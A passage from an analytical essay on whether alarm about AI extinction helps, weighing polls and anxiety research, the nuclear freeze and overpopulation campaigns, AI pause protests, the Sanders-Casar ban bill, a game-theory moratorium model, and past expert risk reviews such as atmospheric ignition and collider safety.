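People can support action on an issue they consider a low priority. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were against it. A government could pass such a law without frightening anyone further. But legislators rarely lose their seats over an issue that 6% of voters put near the top, and companies that oppose a law will follow it much more closely than the voters who support it. Campaigners for alarm are right that broad agreement is not the same as political pressure, but the polls don't show that more fear would create that pressure.

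### Worry and impairment

Worry is not harmful in itself, and a worried person can still function well and take sensible precautions. It becomes an impairment when it interferes with sleep, work, school or relationships. Asking people only whether they are concerned doesn't measure that interference, so a high figure in a poll doesn't prove that warnings damage mental health.

In the 1980s, psychologists studied children's fear of nuclear war. William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to more than 1,000 American pupils, and many described fear and hopelessness about the future. But the pupils were not a representative sample, and they could tell from the questions what the researchers were interested in. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor tried to avoid the second problem by including nuclear war in a long list of possible worries. Californian teenagers still ranked it near the top,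 though below the death of a parent. In a national survey of final-year high school pupils, the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in the mid-1970s to about 31% in 1982.

Fewer researchers checked whether the worry did any harm. Michael Newcomb found in 1986 that young American adults with more nuclear anxiety also reported more depression and drug use, but depressed people may worry more about everything. A Finnish study by Kari Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) is more informative because it followed about 600 adolescents for five years. At the end of that period, those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week had roughly twice the odds of a common mental disorder, such as depression or an anxiety disorder. This doesn't prove that the fear caused the disorders, because frequent dread at 16 may be an early symptom of a disorder that would have developed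 anyway. The study does suggest that how often people feel afraid deserves more attention than how many feel any fear.

Caroline Hickman, a British psychotherapist, and her colleagues asked about impairment directly in *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (2021), a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of the respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives, for example their eating, sleeping or studying. These answers are not diagnoses, and people are often wrong about what is making them unhappy. Still, the difference between the two figures shows why surveys need to ask about both worry and impairment.

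Hickman and her colleagues also found more distress among young people who thought their governments were responding badly or had betrayed them. Government inaction may cause distress, but distressed people may also judge governments more harshly. If inaction does cause some of the distress, the worst warning would describe a terrible danger and add that nobody has a plan. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet came close to this. He was honest, and hiding the lack of a plan would have been worse, but anyone who repeats the warning to teenagers could at least tell them what people are doing about the danger.

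Research on distress about AI extinction itself is much weaker. In a questionnaire study in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*, Jwaher Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) reported that more than nine in ten of their 300 participants felt a fear of death connected with AI. That figure probably reflects the sample or the questions more than the public's feelings, given that a quarter of Americans told Quinnipiac two years later that they had little or no concern about AI threatening human survival. The autumn polls don't measure distress well either, because the 38% who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned may include both people who lie awake at night and people who had not thought about the matter before they were asked.

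Young people are the obvious group to study next. The Associated Press and NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people over 60, and Fox News found that worry had grown by 13 points in two years among voters under 30, almost twice the rise among all voters. A useful survey would hide AI in a list of other worries, as Goldenring and Doctor did with nuclear war, and then ask how often people think about AI and whether it keeps them from sleeping or studying. It would also have to ask about extinction and jobs separately, because young people who lose sleep over AI may be worried about their careers.

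## Whether mass campaigns avert feared catastrophes

Someone who fears extinction can do almost nothing about it alone, but can join a campaign. Organisers hope that fear will bring in members, that the members will march, vote and lobby, and that politicians will see more political risk in ignoring the danger than in acting on it. Governments would then restrain themselves or agree on limits with their rivals. But frightened people may stay at home, politicians may satisfy campaigners with a non-binding resolution, and the rival government may not answer to voters. Even a successful campaign can bring about a remedy that does more harm than good.

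The campaigns against the nuclear arms race and against overpopulation are old enough to have produced results. Both began with educated people warning of mass death and attracted a large public.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, wrote a short "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, on condition that both did so and each could verify that the other had. People could understand the proposal without knowing anything about missiles, and they could put it to a vote where they lived. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze in March 1982. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park. That autumn, ten states voted on freeze proposals and nine approved them, with about 60% of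 the total vote in favour.

The campaign did less well in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after amendments had weakened it. The resolution was not binding, and within weeks the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that October, and neither superpower ever adopted it. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, though the strong economy was a major reason for his defeat.

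### What changed Reagan's policy

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The freeze would have left those missiles in place. Historians disagree about how much the campaigners contributed to the treaty.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, gives the movement much of the credit. Early on, members of Reagan's administration talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. In April 1982, as the freeze campaign spread, Reagan began to say that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Robert McFarlane, later his National Security Advisor, told Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a serious threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf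 also finds that public pressure helped get the administration to negotiate.

Others attribute the change to causes other than the freeze campaign. Beth Fischer dates it to the last months of 1983, when Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and learned that a NATO exercise had apparently alarmed Soviet leaders. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted for decades to abolish nuclear weapons. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, credited the arms build-up that the campaigners had opposed.

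Some of these accounts are compatible, since a president who disliked nuclear weapons might still have needed voters to make negotiation attractive. But the timing suggests that the campaign doesn't deserve most of the credit. The arms talks that began under public pressure collapsed in late 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out over new American missiles in Europe. By the time Reagan signed the treaty, the campaign was well past its peak and Gorbachev had been in power for more than two years. The campaign probably changed what Reagan said and hastened the first talks, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement, and the campaign couldn't bring one to power.

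Fear may also have influenced Reagan directly. He wrote in his diary that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed". This is roughly what Günther Anders hoped for, a powerful man who could finally picture what he was able to do. But Reagan was reacting to a film, and the demonstration by a million people in a park may have contributed nothing to his reaction.

### Nuclear winter and its revision

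The scientific claim that nuclear war might kill everyone reached the public only in the autumn of 1983, after the freeze campaign's largest rally and most of its votes. On 30 October, the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan described it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. He and four colleagues published their calculations in *Science* in December. They estimated that smoke from burning cities and forests could block enough sunlight to lower temperatures in continental interiors to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. In a companion paper, biologists concluded that nobody could rule out human extinction.

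The calculation used a model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or seasons and no oceans to give off heat. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, they found much weaker cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn". In 1986 they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They didn't claim that nuclear war was safe, since failed harvests could still starve more people than the bombs killed.

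Sagan lost more credibility in 1991 when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt harvests across South Asia, which it didn't. But later researchers revived part of the nuclear winter theory. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that severe cooling could last about a decade. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have disputed how much soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling.

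Gorbachev said in 2000 that the nuclear winter studies had been a great stimulus for him to act. Politicians often give flattering reasons for their decisions, but Soviet scientists had run similar models, so he would at least have heard about the danger from people he trusted. If he was right, a warning that scientists had partly withdrawn by 1986 helped produce the 1987 treaty, so a warning can do good even when it is partly wrong. This doesn't justify exaggeration, because Sagan and his colleagues had published their assumptions, and other scientists could correct them within three years. Nobody can yet correct an AI extinction scenario in this way, because its decisive steps don't come with calculations that others can rerun.

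### The overpopulation alarm

Paul Ehrlich, lead author on the biologists' paper, had already raised a famous alarm in *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne in 1968. The book opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. It sold about two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* about twenty times. He also helped found Zero Population Growth, which campaigned for smaller families.

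The famines of the 1970s killed a few million people, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted, and often did not result from a general shortage of food. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Many people starved because they had lost their wages and could not afford food. Ehrlich had also doubted that India could feed 200 million more people by 1980, but Indian farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and increased the harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the average person now has more to eat.

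Ehrlich later said that some of his forecasts were only scenarios, and that the book had made people take population seriously. The second defence is a version of the preparedness paradox, and here we can test it. Harvests rose mainly because of new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation. Plant breeders had started that work long before the book appeared, and Ehrlich doubted it would be enough. Birth rates also fell, but too slowly to explain why hundreds of millions of people didn't starve in the decade after publication. The alarm therefore did little to prevent the famines Ehrlich predicted.

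### Sterilisation in India

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, then promoted a mass sterilisation campaign. Officials could lose their pay if they missed their quotas. Some made sterilisation a condition for housing, licences or hospital treatment, and police rounded up men in several places. Doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before. A commission of inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Voters removed the government in March 1977, and the number of sterilisations fell below a million the following year.

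India's efforts to limit births began before *The Population Bomb*. The country adopted a national family planning programme in 1952, sixteen years before the book, and some states were already paying men to have vasectomies when it was published. In the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson used American food aid to press India to do more to limit population growth. In *Fatal Misconception*, the historian Matthew Connelly traces the idea of controlling other people's fertility through decades of work by foundations, aid agencies and governments, including India's own.

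But the alarm made coercion easier to defend, because people who believe that hundreds of millions are about to starve are likely to tolerate a lot to prevent it. When an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and offered helicopters and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, visited India in late 1976, during the sterilisation campaign, and praised the government's political will.

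So the alarm helped to excuse the abuse and probably helped to fund it, but the government could carry it out on that scale only because it had suspended elections and silenced critics. This supports the earlier worry about drastic measures against AI. Campaigners who call for such measures cannot assume that a government will stop where they would, especially if it doesn't have to face voters.

### Why people signed the pause letter

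The first large campaign against advanced AI began with the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause for at least six months. Soon afterwards, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course paper titled *Why They're Worried* (2023). They received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Hardly anyone had expected a pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and one person hadn't read the whole letter.

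They had signed to be heard. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, because each was afraid to slow down while the others kept going. Others hoped to alert regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. The sample is small, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, but the responses show that counting signatures is a poor way to measure how many experts fear extinction. The freeze campaign's supporters were similarly mixed, since someone could vote for it because they feared nuclear war or because they disliked military spending.

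No laboratory paused, but governments did respond, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that warnings from experts triggered the response. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. At Britain's summit the next month, 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks in a joint declaration. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to study AI safety. The timing suggests that the warnings had an effect, but ChatGPT had amazed politicians at the same time and might have prompted some of these measures without any letter. The gains were also fragile. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

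In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a stronger statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, signed it. The ban had no end date, so companies couldn't satisfy the demand by waiting a few months. But the statement did not specify who would decide when scientists agreed. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that if America stopped alone, it would give an enormous advantage to China, where Alibaba had announced more than $53 billion of investment in pursuit of superintelligence. A year later, no country had adopted the ban.

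### Marches and walkouts

Few people have taken to the streets over the risk of extinction from AI. On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models, described such protests as part of a peaceful movement. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds of people walked from near the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November in another march, organised by PauseAI's British branch. Turnout was still in the hundreds even though the Hugging Face breach, Coxon's resignation and several months of headlines had come between the two marches.

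The November protesters did fear extinction. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes one of them, a 33-year-old called Chris, who said AI "could potentially extinguish human life" and admitted that this sounded like science fiction. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems.

By then some of the executives the February marchers had addressed had called for AI development to slow down, though not to pause. It is hard to credit the 300 marchers with this, because so much else had happened in the meantime.

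An American protest drew on a much wider range of grievances. On 20 October students and activists held a "National Walkout to Freeze AI", with more than 50 locations expected to take part. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among the partners, and also displays Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction.

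Many of the people who walked out had other concerns. At Florida A&M University, they talked about surveillance and hiring by algorithm, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Colorado, Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quotes an environmental engineering student worried about the climate and programmers' jobs, and an organiser who wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres.

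A broad coalition can offer more votes, as the freeze campaign found, but its members may accept different concessions. If a state blocked a data centre, the Denver organiser would have won something, but Chris in London would have won very little because the company could build it elsewhere. In November voters in many places opposed data centres on the ballot, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes this mainly to electricity bills, noise and other local effects. Politicians can satisfy those voters without addressing superintelligence.

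### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have turned the campaigners' demand into a bill. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned in public, and introduced it later that month. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also halt work on other advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the "corporate death penalty".

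*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that might cover models already on sale. A later description requires a system to exceed human abilities across most fields, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which is much closer to what people fear.

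The temporary pause is broad too. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a level GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Unless the bill makes exceptions, this could stop a company from repairing a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people use.

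Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Sanders cited Reagan's talks with Gorbachev as proof that rivals can agree to protect humanity. But his bill is more exposed to the objection about China than the freeze was, because it would stop American companies first and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, while the freeze would have bound both sides from the start.

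Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations the day before the bill appeared, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning, since he was proposing it as a new name for all AI. The bill went to committees in both chambers, and neither chamber had passed it when Democrats won control of the House and Senate on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari asked her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. If it passes and Trump vetoes it, they will need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. As of December 2026, the campaign has gained a bill and more sympathetic committees but has not restrained any laboratory.

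### When a moratorium would serve a state's interest

Roussel and colleagues use a model from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to argue that a government will sometimes stop even if its rival might continue. Critics of a moratorium usually deny this. In the model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W is the advantage of winning. If a catastrophe occurs, both score −C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

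Racing against a paused rival also improves a state's chance of winning. The advantage depends on σ, which represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and is smaller when σ is larger. If P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and s is the chance that racing ends safely (0.85 here), the state should pause alongside a paused rival when

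C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1, where B = (1 − s) ÷ σ.

A similar formula gives the higher value of C at which a state should pause even if its rival races. The table applies both formulas to two equally capable states. The last row sets the risk at 1% but keeps the first row's speed advantage. The model doesn't cover this combination because it links risk to speed advantage.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
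|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage to winning (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| As in the first row, but with a 1% risk | 38 | 171 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Fear alone isn't enough, and the states need some way to check on each other, as the freeze campaigners understood. When one state is clearly ahead, its lead may allow it to pause, while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up.

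This gives campaigners reason to expect that fear could work. If they convince a government that losing control of AI would be bad enough, pausing is in its own interest and the agreement holds without goodwill. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions have been moving in that direction since 2023, and cite open letters, polls and the new safety institutes.

The argument depends heavily on the 15% risk estimate, which comes from surveys of AI researchers. A government that put the risk at 1%, but expected a pause to slow it just as much, would join only if it considered catastrophe at least 38 times as bad as winning is good. Someone who fears literal extinction may think it far worse than that. But politicians who consider the danger a hoax won't accept either figure for the risk, and the polls measure voters' beliefs, which the government may not share.

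The model's pause is also less restrictive than a real ban. A state that pauses can still win the race, with no risk of catastrophe, so pausing amounts to building superintelligence slowly and safely. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, nobody would build it, so governments would give up its benefits as well as its risks. The model also leaves out cheating, further rounds, other countries and domestic politics, as its authors partly acknowledge. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, but it gives little idea of how close any government is to stopping.

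### Violence and the campaigners' response

Prosecutors say that at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction". Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that the document also listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors and advocated killing them.

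The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, as well as federal charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health. Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near Altman's house. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether they had been aiming at him. That incident is therefore not evidence of violence caused by fear of AI.

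Campaigners condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI and a separate protest group, Stop AI, said the suspect had never been a member of either. But he had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one he wrote that "it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

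PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make such attacks less likely, because people with no legitimate outlet for their fears may act alone. That is plausible, but this case does little to support it, since the suspect had found a peaceful group and talked to its members. The case is also poor evidence that warnings of extinction generally lead to violence, because millions of people have heard them and very few have attacked anyone. It does suggest that someone can believe warnings like those of Yudkowsky and Soares without accepting their rejection of private violence.

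The nuclear freeze campaign had a comparable episode. In December 1982 Norman Mayer, a 66-year-old opponent of nuclear weapons, parked a van at the Washington Monument and threatened to blow it up unless the country debated the nuclear danger. Police shot him dead that evening and found no explosives. The House still passed its freeze resolution five months later.

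## When experts examined a feared catastrophe themselves

Carl Sagan described nuclear winter in a Sunday newspaper magazine about two months before his calculations appeared in a journal. Other scientists who noticed a possible catastrophe worked on it among themselves first, and the public heard about it late or hardly at all. People who want society to keep to research and debate can cite these cases, since none of the catastrophes happened. That doesn't prove the scientists' inquiries were good enough, because they may have been lucky or there may never have been any danger.

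### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group working on the atomic bomb whether its heat might set the atmosphere on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy, which could make neighbouring nuclei fuse in turn and spread the reaction around the Earth. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, thought this serious enough to take to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear theorist, looked at the numbers and quickly decided that it wouldn't happen.

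A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret report dated August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that the nuclei would react practically every time they touched, which was much too pessimistic. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the worst temperature they were only about 1.6 times as large, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and a further loss of energy to light would have stopped the reaction anyway.

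This is a good way to build a safety argument, because the exaggerated assumption leaves room for mistakes elsewhere. But the report came a year after the first atomic test of July 1945. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier report in 1943, but it isn't certain that they used the same reasoning there. The 1946 report also ends by calling further work "highly desirable", since the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

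The best-known number in the story is doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account, and the 1946 report gives no probability. If the figure were real, the scientists would have accepted a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive.

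Few people could have objected, because the project was secret. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who wrote about the episode, found no evidence that the scientists told any civilian leader about the danger. Hitler apparently did hear of it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes an account in which he was displeased that the Earth under his rule might become "a glowing star". At the American test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world, though according to Inside Science the physicists already knew it couldn't. Even so, when James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw the flash, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

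The verdict has held up. In 1979 two scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, worked out what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would have to be equivalent to 20 million megatons of TNT. The original inquiry had taken up some of a few physicists' time. In 1946 another physicist, Percy Bridgman, worried that people might turn against science altogether if they learned that scientists had run such a risk on flimsy evidence.

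### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Unlike the physicists who could calculate whether air would burn, molecular biologists in the early 1970s could not calculate what a new kind of bacterium would do. They had just learned to move genes from one organism to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, called him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

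In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The scientists feared cancers and epidemics, not extinction. They had no legal power to stop anyone, but researchers seem to have complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, such as more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments entirely. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines.

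The guidelines didn't stay strict for long, because scientists could test their fears. In one experiment in a high-security laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to it. The bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus. The NIH began to relax the rules at the end of the 1970s, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it as an overreaction. But the pause had done little harm, and the rules were easy to loosen because the people who had asked for them were willing to say they'd been too worried.

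Critics usually say the biologists left everyone else out. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes cites the historian Luis Campos, who describes a messy meeting where people talked about technical matters and hardly discussed who would be affected. By his account, they didn't start work on guidelines until the lawyers there mentioned liability. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to make weapons with genetic engineering, and no agreement among well-meaning researchers in California could have stopped it.

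Some outsiders did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for several months while a board of local citizens studied them. The board heard from scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards. Researchers had dreaded the review, but its conclusion was close to their own view.

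### Colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

Physicists who build particle colliders have had to explain several times why their machines won't destroy the Earth. A collider smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), about to start up on Long Island, might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it wouldn't. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), he added, apparently as an afterthought, that it might produce "strangelets". Wilczek meant to calm people and thought a disaster implausible, but newspapers and broadcasters took up the question, and his letter gave people something new to fear.

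A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. One that was stable and negatively charged could attract and convert nuclei, growing until it consumed the planet. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the conditions this would require. Strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps, carry a negative charge that theory disfavours, and be small enough for RHIC to make.

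The laboratory asked four physicists, one of them Wilczek, to look into it. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined black holes, strangelets and a third fear, that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, in a bubble that would spread at the speed of light. It concluded that all three were "firmly excluded". Much of the case for safety was an argument from cosmic rays, particles that reach us from space:

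1. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce.
2. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, they would have destroyed a great many by now.
3. The Moon and the stars are still there.
4. Collisions of this kind are therefore either harmless or so rarely harmful that a few years of them in a laboratory add almost nothing to the danger.

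The argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on which theory of matter is correct, because cosmic rays have already caused similar collisions without destroying the Moon. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes two gaps in this argument. One is that whatever a cosmic ray makes when it hits the Moon keeps moving very fast and may pass straight through. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave something almost at rest, which has much more time to do damage.

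In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz closed this gap for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions made, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, which limits how many strangelets there can be. From this they calculated a risk of less than two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. They called the machine safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but admitted that one could always invent a kind of strangelet to which their argument did not apply.

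The second gap went unnoticed until 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so every observer would see a safe history even if planets often blew up. They repaired the argument using the date at which the Earth formed. If planets were constantly being destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, before disaster could strike, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

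### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva, revived the worry about black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory had since undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's argument that colliders couldn't make black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporating.

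Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore made a case that didn't depend on evaporation alone. As Ord and colleagues summarise it, several theories independently predict that small black holes decay. If they don't, the ones that cosmic rays create should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them and we would already have seen the damage. If they neither decay nor keep their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or have already destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

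The official *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) reached the same conclusion and added that RHIC's results had strengthened the case against strangelets. Four of its five authors worked at CERN, which was building the collider. They were among the people best able to do the calculation, but they badly wanted a particular answer. Ord and his colleagues suggest having a second team argue for danger, with the two teams criticising each other in turn.

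People were still frightened after CERN published its safety reports. Opponents sued in Hawaii and in Europe to stop the collider. The judge in Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics. Television channels around the world counted down to the collider's first day in September 2008. In India, a father said that his 16-year-old daughter had killed herself after watching reports that the world was about to end.

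RHIC ran for about 25 years, and the LHC has been producing high-energy collisions since 2010. Neither has harmed anyone. This is consistent with the safety reports, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning it is not strong evidence that the reports were right.

### When the calculation may be wrong

The corrected estimates of collider risk are extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue against taking such numbers at face value, because a safety report can only give the probability of disaster on the assumption that its reasoning is sound.

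Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the argument in the report is sound. The probability people should care about is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

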